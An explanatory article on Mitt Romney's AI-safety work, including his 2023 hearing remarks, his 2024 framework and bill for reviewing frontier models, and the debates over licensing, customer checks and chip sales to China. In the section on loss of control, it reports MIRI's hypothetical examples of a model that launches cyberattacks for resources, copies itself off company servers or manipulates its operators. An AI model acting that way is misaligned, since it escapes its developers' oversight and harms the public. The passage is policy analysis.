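# Mitt Romney on catastrophic AI risk, China and federal regulation

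## What did Romney say about the dangers of AI?

Mitt Romney is an American businessman and Republican politician who represented Utah in the United States Senate from January 2019 to January 2025. According to The Harvard Independent, he began as a consultant, co-founded the investment firm Bain Capital and served as its chief executive, then left to run the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. He was governor of Massachusetts from 2003 to 2007 and the Republican nominee for president in 2012, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *America at 250 and Beyond* (2026). Late in his Senate term, he took up the dangers of artificial intelligence. In April 2024, he and three other senators published a framework for federal oversight of the most advanced AI models, and that December he introduced a bill on the subject.

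Romney did this work mainly as ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party, of the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight, part of the Senate's homeland security committee. In September 2023, the month the subcommittee held its hearing on AI, he announced that he would not run again, CBS News reported. He had less than sixteen months left in office.

The debate Romney joined was largely about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, explained to the subcommittee why these models fit badly into existing law. His testimony is in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), the official transcript of the hearing. Older AI systems learn one task from data about that task, such as recognising cats from pictures of cats, so whichever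 agency oversees a field can oversee the AI in it. A model trained on nearly the whole internet will give advice on medicine, money and the design of a nuclear submarine, so no single agency is the obvious one to oversee it.

Nearly all the dangers Romney described were forms of misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm, as when terrorists get a model's help in making a pathogen. The other danger people worry about is loss of control, in which a system causes harm by acting against its makers' intentions, even if no one malicious is involved. Keeping a model away from criminals would not prevent loss of control, so the two dangers need different remedies. Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, raised both in her opening remarks, saying she wanted AI that criminals could not easily abuse and that could not easily behave in unexpected ways.

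### Utah, August 2023

In the summer of 2023, Romney gave technology entrepreneurs in Provo, Utah, a list of five great risks to the country and put AI first, ahead of China, climate change, the national debt and the decline of social ties, according to TechBuzz News. He was worried about LLaMA 2, a model that Meta had made free for anyone to download the month before. He said Congress could punish Americans who made fake videos of presidential candidates, but not people in China or Russia who did the same with a model they already had.

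Romney told students at the University of Utah that AI "terrified" him. The talk was on 21 August, according to the Hinckley Institute's calendar entry for *A Conversation with Senator Mitt Romney* (2023). According to KUER (2023), he mocked the idea of "a bunch of 70-year-olds in the Senate" regulating the technology, but he thought Congress could manage where companies make the chips that AI needs. He also thought it could require tests after a big update, to check that the new version would not let people take over bank accounts or shut down infrastructure. He did not believe anyone could stop AI worldwide, and he advised the students to learn to use it to become more productive.

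His most alarming example also dates from that month. KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing* reports him saying that about 100 scientists in the world could reproduce the smallpox pathogen, and that with AI a million people would be able to, many of them "really bad people". Romney credited the figures to a recent briefing without saying who gave it. The forecast has no date and no estimate of how many of those people would use the ability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had made a smaller claim at a Senate hearing in July, that the AI tools of the day could fill in some of the steps towards a biological weapon.

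### The hearing of 19 September 2023

Romney opened by placing himself "in the camp of being more terrified about AI" rather than among those who expected it to improve everything. He cited an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with access to AI mostly produced better work than consultants without it, and he expected similar gains in government and medical research. But he also saw "enormous risks to humanity at large", to national security and to American jobs, and he said these weighed more heavily in his thinking than the benefits. His office reprinted all of this the same day in a press release, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Romney Leads Senate Hearing on Addressing Potential Threats Posed by AI*.

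He then went through four ideas he had heard from others. The first was an international agreement or consortium on AI. He said people were right to call for coordination between countries, but he did not know how such a body would work, where it would sit or whether it was realistic. The second was a separate federal agency or department whose staff would study AI companies and advise senators like himself. The third was a trial period before the release of each new generation of AI, in which experts would look for ways to abuse it and developers might have to delay the launch until they had fixed the flaws. The fourth was to track who makes powerful chips and where they go, and to restrict where they go. He said he did not know whether this was realistic either.

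None of that is an endorsement, though in August he had gone a little further and told the students that Congress could require testing. His written statement for the hearing, *Opening Statement* (Romney, 2023), is more specific than the speech about both threats and policy. In it he wrote that "perhaps" AI could help bad actors build biological or chemical weapons or attack the electric grid. He asked the witnesses whether the United States should consider licensing the most advanced models, how it could strengthen export controls, and whether it should allow open-source models to spread. He did not mention licensing, the most demanding of these measures, in his spoken remarks.

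All three witnesses had worked on technology inside the federal government. Allen, by then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that armed drones, engineered pathogens and forged video used to be expensive but had become cheap. He said the Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in a month during the battle of Mosul in 2016, with aircraft that typically cost $650.

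Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, gave the starkest testimony. He said existing AI could already help people outside any government cause a pandemic, and that without safeguards one person acting alone would eventually be able to kill millions. He argued that someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to find fissile material, but a contagious pathogen multiplies in human cells. Expert knowledge is therefore the last real barrier to causing a pandemic, he said, and AI lowers it. He asked for six measures, including reports to the government on any cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips, identity checks on customers who run very large computations, and independent assessments of frontier models before and during training and just before release.

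Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted the claim about knowledge. He said information about dangerous pathogens was already very easy to get, and other steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, probably deserved priority. Neither man had data to settle the question. RAND was then running an experiment that compared teams designing a biological weapon with and without AI, and Alstott would not comment on interim results. Romney's smallpox example depends on Alstott being right, because it assumes that a lack of know-how is what stops the million people.

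### "Put someone in charge"

When his turn came for questions, Romney said that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". He said that he understood about half of what the witnesses recommended, and that even this might be an overstatement. They wanted safeguards at various stages of AI development, but he did not know what the stages were. He thought it was unreasonable to expect senators to work this out and draft a bill, saying, "It is just not going to happen."

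Romney took his approach to the problem from business. In his example, the head of a bank who fears that quantum computers will break into the bank's systems puts someone in charge instead of studying quantum computing himself. That person hires experts on each threat and works through the problem piece by piece. Romney asked the witnesses whether the country should do the same, whether the job belonged in the Department of Homeland Security or in a new agency, and how much time there was.

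The answers partly supported him. Alstott thought that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, with the Department of Transportation covering self-driving cars, for example. But he said that no part of government had clear authority to stop someone from making an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed, and that Congress needed to create that authority somewhere. Allen said that a new agency, or a new office inside an existing one, was worth considering. Murdick wanted to begin with reports of actual harms and let any new body grow in stages, because an agency that gets a lot of money at once makes mistakes.

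Two difficulties with Romney's plan came up in the discussion. First, putting someone in charge does not supply the experts. Allen recalled that his old office at the Pentagon had authority for a staff of 100 and received military personnel who might or might not know anything about AI. Second, if Congress delegates the technical rules, it must still decide how much discretion to allow. Romney's argument depends on legislators accepting a good deal of it, but James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, told Allen in an exchange about government data that the phrase "bureaucratic flexibility" made his hair stand on end.

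Romney spoke once more after Allen suggested that the federal government require developers of video-forging software to build in a hidden flaw so that analysts could recognise fakes. Romney replied that this might bind American companies, but that within a few years the Chinese, the Russians and the Iranians would have tools without the flaw. Allen agreed, but defended the measure as a barrier to amateurs.

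### From the framework to retirement

By mid-2024 Romney had a proposal of his own. In Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, published that June, he said that the United States had not regulated conduct that could lead to "existential, or health, or other serious consequences", and that he and his colleagues would like it to. The month before, a bipartisan Senate group led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had issued a plan for AI legislation that largely omitted such dangers. Industry was divided, and IBM's chief privacy officer had told one of Schumer's briefings that she did not consider AI an existential risk and saw no need for licences. Asked whether his proposal would pass that year, Romney called it unlikely, "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election.

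That autumn Romney spoke of AI as one worry among several. At a Foreign Relations Committee hearing in September, he said he was "disturbed" by how America's adversaries had turned cyberspace into a weapon, with AI among their tools, Deseret News (2024) reported. In two speeches in Utah on 8 October, he said that AI might prove more "impactful" than the atom bomb, "and yet, we don't have any regulations on it, no guardrails". He said rogue actors could use it to build weapons, cut off water and electricity or develop a superbug. The phrase "artificial intelligence overlords" in the Deseret News (2024) account is the reporter's. Romney also said that the next generation would probably have to work out the guardrails, since senators had no idea what the technology executives who briefed them were talking about. The speeches came six months after he published his framework and about ten weeks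 before he introduced his bill.

Romney's farewell speech to the Senate on 4 December was mostly about the people he had worked with, his family and the character of the country. The full text in KUER's *Mitt Romney’s farewell address from the Senate floor* (2024) does not mention AI. The national debt headed his list of worries that day, and the one failure he named was over the debt. He introduced the AI bill about two weeks later.

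After leaving office, Romney occasionally returned to the subject. At Harvard on 13 April 2026, he faulted both parties for a lack of leadership on AI and social media and said that dealing with them would take a stronger Congress. He also spoke of things that are "really dangerous to the future of our civilization", but in Harvard Magazine's *At Harvard, Mitt Romney Warns Against ‘Authoritarian’ Presidential Power* the remark ends an answer about children, smartphones and social media, not AI. KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* reported that he complained on X in November 2026 about missing safeguards and chip sales to China.

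### Extinction, odds and loss of control

Romney did not use the word "extinction" at the 2023 hearing, and no press account of his speeches and interviews quotes him using it. Newspapers print only parts of a speech, so he may have said it somewhere. Executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had signed a public letter in May 2023 that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The closest Romney came was "existential", in the Roll Call interview. People in the field usually use that word to mean human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Romney listed it alongside health, in an interview for an article about existential risk, and did not say what he meant by it.

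Romney did not say how likely he thought a catastrophe was. His remark that "the frightening side has the edge" shows which way he leaned, but someone could say that and still think a disaster quite unlikely. His comparison with the atom bomb was about the size of AI's effects.

Romney's examples all involved people misusing AI, whether terrorists, thieves or foreign governments. He did not describe an AI system that escapes human control. Even when he spoke at the hearing of a threat to "humanity", he was asking how to keep the technology from "the world's worst actors". He outlined a trial period to test whether people could abuse a model, but did not mention testing what the model might do unprompted. Others at the hearing did raise the danger of AI escaping human control. Murdick spoke of superintelligent systems that might one day act on their own in the digital and physical worlds,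 though nobody knew how to build them, and he thought there was still time to prepare. Hassan asked about future AI that runs critical infrastructure and behaves in ways nobody intended. Romney spoke directly after that exchange and asked who should be in charge.

He may have had such cases in mind when he talked of "all of the threats", and an agency with the power he described could have dealt with them. But he came closest to the subject in a passage of his written statement on "explainability", the ability to say how an AI system reaches its results. Romney wrote that developers do not fully understand this, and asked how anyone could expect Congress to understand it. He did not go on to ask, as someone worried about loss of control would, how developers can then be sure what the system will do.

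## What would his framework and bill have required?

Romney published his first proposal, a two-page outline, on 16 April 2024 with Senators Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. They attached it to a letter to Schumer and the three senators who led the Senate's AI working group with him. The Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) posted both. The outline included some form of all four ideas Romney had listed at the 2023 hearing, but it reduced the international one to a line about the framework serving as a basis for coordination with other countries.

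In the letter, the senators conceded that a determined person, especially one with training in the field, could already find much of the dangerous information online. They worried about a single tool that would gather it all and give it to a non-expert who typed in simple questions. This claim is more careful than Romney's smallpox example, but it makes a weaker form of the same assumption about know-how.

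### The framework of April 2024

The framework covered only frontier models. To count as one, a model had to be trained using more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, and be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and wanted the government to reconsider it regularly.

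Companies would have had duties at three stages:

- **Hardware.** Anyone selling or renting out large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases or heavy use, and would check who the customers were, foreign ones in particular.
- **Development.** A developer would notify the government before starting to train a frontier model. It would build in safeguards against four "extreme risks" (biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear) and follow cybersecurity standards so that nobody could steal or leak the model.
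- **Deployment.** Before release, the model would go through an evaluation and the developer would need a licence.

The licence would come in tiers. A low-risk model might be licensed for open-source release, which lets anyone download it, while a riskier model might be licensed only for vetted customers or limited public release. The evaluators could consider only the safeguards against the four risks, so they could not refuse a licence over other concerns such as bias or job losses.

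The senators offered four possible overseers without choosing one: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of existing agencies. The committee would be modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. Whichever body Congress chose would employ AI scientists and borrow weapons specialists from elsewhere in government. KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* noted that the letter contained few specifics. Romney called the proposal "a starting point for discussion" in a press release from Senator Jack Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The senators took comments until 17 May.

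### What changed in the bill

Romney introduced the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), on 19 December 2024 with the same three colleagues and Maggie Hassan. The sponsors chose the Commerce Department, which would have had 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. Eight named departments and agencies would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more, and the office could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules on pay and dismissal. The bill authorised $50 million for the office but did not specify how many years it would cover, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

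The sponsors also added radiological threats to the list. These were not among the original four risks, although the sponsors' April letter had cited an experiment in which the researcher Matt Korda got a chatbot to produce instructions for a dirty bomb.

The bill's biggest change was to drop the framework's licensing requirement. The framework barred a developer from releasing a model until the government agreed, while the bill allowed the release unless the government prohibited it. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, calls this a "presumption of approval", although the phrase is not in the bill. The bill also dropped the licensing tiers. The government could prohibit a release or allow it, but no clause provided for approving a model for vetted customers only. Developers would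 no longer have had to notify the government before training a model.

Romney's public statement also became narrower. In April he spoke of enormous risks to national security "and our humanity at large". In December he used almost the same sentence but left out humanity.

### Which models, and what their developers would do

The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. A covered model also had to be either general-purpose or designed for outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The bill added a third test, that people in the United States could use the model. This would cover foreign models available to Americans, but it is hard to reconcile with the duties that apply during training, when a model may have no users yet. The sponsors evidently meant those duties to start early, since they defined a developer to include anyone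 taking steps to begin a training run.

When Romney introduced the bill, no publicly known model was over the threshold. The first was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It did not count further-trained versions of a model separately, but the bill's definition of a developer includes people who fine-tune a covered model. The office might therefore have had many more models to deal with.

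A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models. In May, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, sent Romney's office comments on the framework. MIRI (2024) pointed out that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a 10^26 model with an eighth of the computation and escape the law. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly. Under the bill, the commerce secretary would recommend changes at least every two years, but only Congress could make them.

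During training, developers would have to follow the office's standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. They would also have to follow cybersecurity standards to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. They would report to the office on both.

Before releasing a model, the developer would run an evaluation designed by the office, which the sponsors called a "take-home test". It would measure whether the model's outputs raised the listed risks above a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model. The baseline therefore includes what a person could do with textbooks, the internet and smaller AI models. It excludes help from other covered frontier models, so a developer could not defend a dangerous model by showing that a competitor's model would help terrorists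 just as much.

### One model, from data centre to appeal

The bill would require a data centre's owner to report its name and the centre's location if the centre can perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at full theoretical speed, a centre of that size would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model to the threshold of 10^26 operations, and any further training would take the model over it. Real training runs do not reach full speed, and at a third of it the run would take about five weeks. A centre half the size would not have to be reported, but at full speed it could train the same model in just over 23 days.

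The company runs the evaluation and sends the office the results with a written notice. The under secretary then decides whether to open a review. In a review, the office scores the company's results against a standard rubric, asks for more material if it needs it, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. If it decides they are not and prohibits the release, it must explain why. The company can then fix the model and ask for a re-review, which the office must carry out and prioritize. The company can also appeal to the secretary of commerce. The table assumes that the company does both, one after the other, and files each request on the day it receives the unfavorable decision.

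| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| Office accepts the notice | No limit given | 0 |
| Office finishes its review | 90 days | 90 |
| Office notifies the company of the prohibition | 5 days | 95 |
| Office finishes the re-review | 90 days | 185 |
| Office notifies the company of the result | 5 days | 190 |
| Secretary decides the appeal | 90 days | 280 |

A company that skipped the re-review and appealed at once would get a decision by day 185. A company that released a prohibited model would face fines of up to $1 million a day, and anyone who did so knowingly could go to prison for up to ten years. The fines, but not the prison terms, would also apply to breaches of any other duty in the bill, such as failing to report a data centre.

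### Gaps in the wording

The company in the example might not have had to wait at all. The bill requires an evaluation before deployment and describes the review as "pre-deployment", but it forbids outright only the release of models that the under secretary has already prohibited. No clause sets a waiting period after the notice, so a developer could send it on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. The sponsors can hardly have intended this, since their summary describes a 90-day window for the under secretary's review. The commerce secretary could have fixed the problem by regulation, because the bill allows rules on the timing of developers' duties.

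Without such a regulation, a late prohibition could still work against a model that runs on the company's own servers. "Deploy" includes providing access, so the company would presumably have to cut off its customers. The prohibition would do little about an open-source model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

The office could have prohibited a model only after reviewing it, and it would have had to finish the review within 90 days of accepting the notice. No clause would have let the office reopen the case if someone later discovered that the model could help design a pathogen.

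Internal use is a clearer omission, because to "deploy" a model means to release it, sell it or otherwise give access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore use a model in its own research for years without running the evaluation or notifying anyone. The red-teaming and cybersecurity standards would still have applied to developers that released nothing, so internal models would have faced some regulation.

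### Loss of control

The sponsors deliberately limited the tests to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Under the bill, the under secretary "may not require" evaluations for anything else. Seven months earlier, MIRI had called the framework "an excellent first step" but objected that it dealt only with misuse. MIRI argued that developers understand so little about how their models work internally that they cannot predict how a model will behave in a new situation, and that a catastrophe could follow even when the user means well. Its examples were a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, copies itself out of the company's computers or deliberately manipulates the people operating it. MIRI's main recommendation was to make developers test for such behaviour, starting during training, because a dangerous model can do harm before its release.

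One possible reply, from the senators' letter, is that they meant the framework to sit alongside proposals on other risks. MIRI's own comments suggest a better one, which is that loss of control is harder to test for than misuse. Evaluators can test for misuse by asking experts which actions would be most dangerous and checking whether the model helps with them. To test for loss of control, they have to find out everything the model can do, and MIRI admitted that the science for this was missing. Legally requiring a test that nobody knows how to run might produce little but paperwork. MIRI thought the difficulty was a reason to do the research, not to leave the risk out. The bill made some room for that research, since the office would study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and report to Congress every two years. But the office could not have required a new kind of test based on what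 it found.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, described its scope differently. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie wrote that the bill would guard against the "misuse and misalignment" of frontier models. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The bill does not use the word and would address at best a small part of the problem. Its definition of red-teaming includes a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only in connection with the five listed risks. Testers might therefore look for a model that starts a cyberattack unprompted, but they would have no duty to look for one that lies to its operators about something unrelated to those risks. The evaluation before release is narrower still, because it compares the model with what a person could do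 without it.

MIRI also wanted outside audits because, it said, AI companies should not grade "their own homework". The sponsors proposed a compromise in which the developer would run the test, but the government would design it and could assess the results.

### Licences or lawsuits

IBM objected to licensing altogether. Chris Padilla, its vice president for government affairs, told reporters in mid-2024 that the government should instead hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause, "basically, through the courts", Roll Call reported. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, argued in an article carried by IT-Online that licences would raise costs, hurt small companies and open-source developers, and entrench the few firms able to afford the process.

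IBM supported a role for the courts, but a limited one. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) had told senators the year before that AI needed no new liability framework, because judges could mostly apply existing common law. She also wanted regulators, not private lawsuits, to enforce any new rules on AI. The two positions are compatible, since people could still sue for negligence, but IBM's alternative to a licence was largely existing law.

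Lawsuits also come after the harm. They may be enough when a chatbot gives bad financial advice, because the victims can recover their money, but they are a poor remedy for an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions of people and cost more than any company could pay. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in a report quoted by Roll Call that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

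Krishna's point about small companies is weaker against these proposals than against licensing in general, because a start-up training a modest model from scratch would not come near 10^26 operations. The point about open source is harder to dismiss. Padilla argued that a large community of developers can find more dangers in an open model than one company can find in its own. MIRI replied, in effect, that the same openness lets anyone cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. It advised regulators to treat an open model as if it had no such training. An office that followed this advice might have prohibited open models that it would have allowed as paid services, and without the tiered licence it had no formal option between allowing and prohibiting a model.

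Dropping the licence brought the sponsors somewhat closer to IBM's position, and IBM later shifted slightly towards theirs. In an interview that PYMNTS (2026) dates to 5 May 2026, Krishna accepted government security reviews of AI models provided they took "a few days or a few weeks" (Fox Business, *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*). Romney's bill allowed 90 days for reviews.

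Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that worked on catastrophic risks, said the bill would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation" in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). He did not estimate the gain in security or the effect on innovation. He also described the fines as a penalty for "known violations", but only the prison sentence depends on knowledge, so a company that broke a rule by mistake could still have been fined.

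### Who is a foreign customer?

The know-your-customer rules would have applied to sellers of advanced chips and to cloud providers, which rent out computing power. These companies would have had to record each foreign customer's name, internet address and true owners, and where the customer would use the product. They would also have had to report customers who might threaten national security. The bill sets no minimum purchase, so unless the office added one, the rules would have covered a foreigner renting a single server as well as a laboratory training a frontier model.

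Rules that apply only to foreigners still affect Americans, because a seller has to find out which customers are foreign. The Commerce Department's similar plan for cloud providers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), had the same problem. *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explained that providers would have to collect enough information from every potential customer to tell foreigners from Americans.

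The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) sets out the privacy objection most fully, though it concerns the department's plan and predates Romney's bill. The group, a Washington non-profit, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers. But it pointed out that a driving licence does not prove that someone is American, because foreign visitors can get one. Providers would therefore ask for passports, green cards and perhaps birth certificates, and many would keep copies in case of an audit. Those files would attract the hackers the plan was meant to stop, and a leak would expose journalists and dissidents.

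Romney's bill would have made checking customers a little less intrusive. It counts anyone in the United States as a "United States person", whatever their citizenship, so a seller might only need to know where a customer is, rather than ask for a passport. But customers can disguise their location online. The bill also calls for privacy protections and leaves the office to write them.

The Center for Democracy & Technology also argued that the department could not override the Stored Communications Act by regulation. The act generally requires the government to get a subpoena, a court order or a warrant to make a cloud provider hand over customer records. Congress could override that requirement with a new law, but Romney's bill does not mention the act, so cloud providers could have argued that the older, more specific law still protected their customers' records.

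## How did he combine regulation with competition against China?

Romney saw safety rules and competition with China as compatible. He and his co-sponsors wanted measures that would keep hostile governments from getting dangerous AI and keep American companies ahead. He made this case partly in his own remarks but mostly in documents he signed with other senators.

The April 2024 letter, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed, warned that "terrorists or adversarial nation state regimes" might misuse frontier models, without saying which was likelier. Romney often had states in mind. At the 2023 hearing he named China, Russia and Iran, and at the Foreign Relations Committee in September 2024 he complained about how America's adversaries used cyberspace.

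The four senators wrote in their letter that, whatever Congress did about AI's risks, American industry had to be able to "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries". By December, the bill's title included the words "Preserving American Dominance". Senator King's office said in *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024) that the new review office would put national security first while ensuring that American industry stayed "dominant". Neither the letter nor King's account of the bill names China as the adversary.

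Some of the proposed rules serve both aims. A spy who copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run without paying for it, so cybersecurity standards protect the American lead over China as well as the public. Under the know-your-customer rules, the government would have learned which foreigners were buying computing power. The sponsors also kept the burden small by covering only the largest models and presuming approval.

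The test before release fits less well. It could stop an American company from handing a hostile state a dangerous tool, but a state with an equally good model would not need the American one. A terrorist could also download a Chinese model if its developer had made it public. The safeguards therefore keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands only while no comparable foreign model is available. Romney raised the same problem in 2023, when he replied to Allen that America's rivals would soon have video-forging tools without the hidden flaw.

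Controlling chip exports is a way to preserve that lead, because American law can make it harder for a laboratory in Beijing to train its models, even though it cannot require the laboratory to test them. But the provisions King's office lists include no new export limits. Romney had asked the 2023 witnesses how to strengthen export controls, but he left the limits to the executive branch, which had first restricted advanced chips in 2022.

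### The post of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, almost two years after leaving office, Romney accused Washington of doing the opposite of what he wanted. "We rushed AI along without regulating safeguards" to stay ahead of China, he wrote on X, while selling China "the very chips they'd need to get ahead of us". He added, "Smells of profit, corruption and perhaps worse." KSL printed the post, which spread quickly among journalists, according to *Mitt Romney Warns Trump's Nvidia-China Scandal 'Smells' of Something 'Worse' Than Corruption* (Griffing, 2026). The commentator Molly Jong-Fast replied that "perhaps worse" was "doing some heavy lifting".

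The day before, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) recounts that Huang had resigned earlier that month amid reports of alleged affairs, including one with a woman whom American officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. President Trump had called into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return, according to a Semafor report cited in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman). Romney's post does not name Trump or Huang and does not mention Nvidia.

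His first claim, that safeguards were missing, is largely right if he meant a binding federal review like the one he had proposed, because Congress had not passed one. He also had grounds for linking their absence to competition with China. In a 2025 document, the Senate Commerce Committee argued that the United States "must beat China in the AI race" and contrasted entrepreneurial freedom with European "command-and-control" policies.

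### What Washington let Nvidia and AMD sell

The claim about chips is partly right. In 2025 the Trump administration at first restricted chip sales to China. That December it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, in return for giving the government a share of the revenue. AMD also received an exemption. Aaronson (2026), in *The case of Nvidia and the growing risk of AI and corruption*, adds that the terms may be unlawful. She cites the Congressional Research Service, which reported that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a statute bars the licensing bureau from charging for licences.

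In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced an effective presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), sellers had to show that the exports would not leave American customers short and that the buyers had screening procedures. The chips also had to pass independent testing in the United States.

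Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the results public five days before Romney's post, using a power in export-control law to release licensing records that are normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the department had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent, counting their subsidiaries, could each receive 150,000 chips, and Alibaba could receive 75,000.

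Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. But some buyers joined that list only after the department had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

The records show that sales were approved, but do not establish that China received any of these chips. The tables, dated 11 May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped", and EconoTimes relays a report that Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences. China may have received other chips, since members of both parties were investigating whether restricted chips had reached the country. Romney's claim would have been better supported if he had written that Washington agreed to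 sell China the chips.

### The charge of corruption

In the post, Romney offered no evidence of corruption. His phrase "smells of" expresses a suspicion, and he did not say whom he suspected or what would be worse than corruption.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of the chips being diverted to someone else as "low". He concluded that the Commerce Department "just took Nvidia's word for it", according to Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026). He also cited a report in The Information that the department had approved some licences over objections from the State Department, the Energy Department and the Pentagon. If true, this points to a careless or compliant review, but it does not show that anyone took a bribe. Aaronson, who directs a technology policy institute at George Washington University, does use the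 word corruption, and accuses Huang of swaying policy with flattery and donations.

However, Orton reports that Trump, citing the attorney general, said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Trump had lobbied for Huang's return, and his statement was about Huang, not the officials who granted the licences.

These complaints could also apply to Romney's own plan. Aaronson argues that export controls invite corruption because they give officials discretion over very valuable goods. Romney's bill would have given an office in the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls, discretion over the release of frontier models, based on tests run by the developers. Staff lent by other agencies might have helped, but Commerce would have made the decision.

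### Would safety rules cost the lead?

In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", estimated the American lead over China at only six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it, according to Moriarty's *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). Sacks was not discussing Romney's bill, but the bill's deadlines show why his argument is persuasive. A 90-day review would take up half of a six-month lead, or a third of a nine-month one. The slowest route through re-review and appeal would take 280 days, which would use up even a nine-month lead.

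Falling behind could also do harm beyond lost sales. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), from his office, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argued that no amount of regulation would stop AI and that slowing down would let China write the rules for the next century. On this view, a safety law could defeat its own purpose, because the world would end up using models the law doesn't cover.

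The best answer is that a review delays a model's release, not the research behind it. While the office read the results for one model, the company could train the next and use the finished one internally. It would lose revenue and user feedback, which matter, but not 90 days of progress. The standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity might slow the work itself, though Sacks was estimating the size of the lead, not the delay such rules would cause.

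The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* offered a conservative version of Romney's position. It argued that the United States could regulate and innovate, and that China would win if nobody used American technology, not because China had less oversight. Federal standards would give people a reason to trust American systems. That is plausible for banks and hospitals, but a buyer who cares mostly about price may not pay extra for a model that has passed a test for biological weapons.

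### Would chip sales help China catch up?

Supporters of chip sales also want the whole world, including China, to use American technology. They argue that if Chinese developers build their software around Nvidia's chips, switching will be hard and Washington will still be able to cut off their supply. In their view, a ban would leave the Chinese market to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, who would earn money to improve their chips, while Nvidia would lose revenue it could spend on research. Someone who believes this can favour light rules at home and sales abroad without the contradiction Romney saw, because both policies spread American technology.

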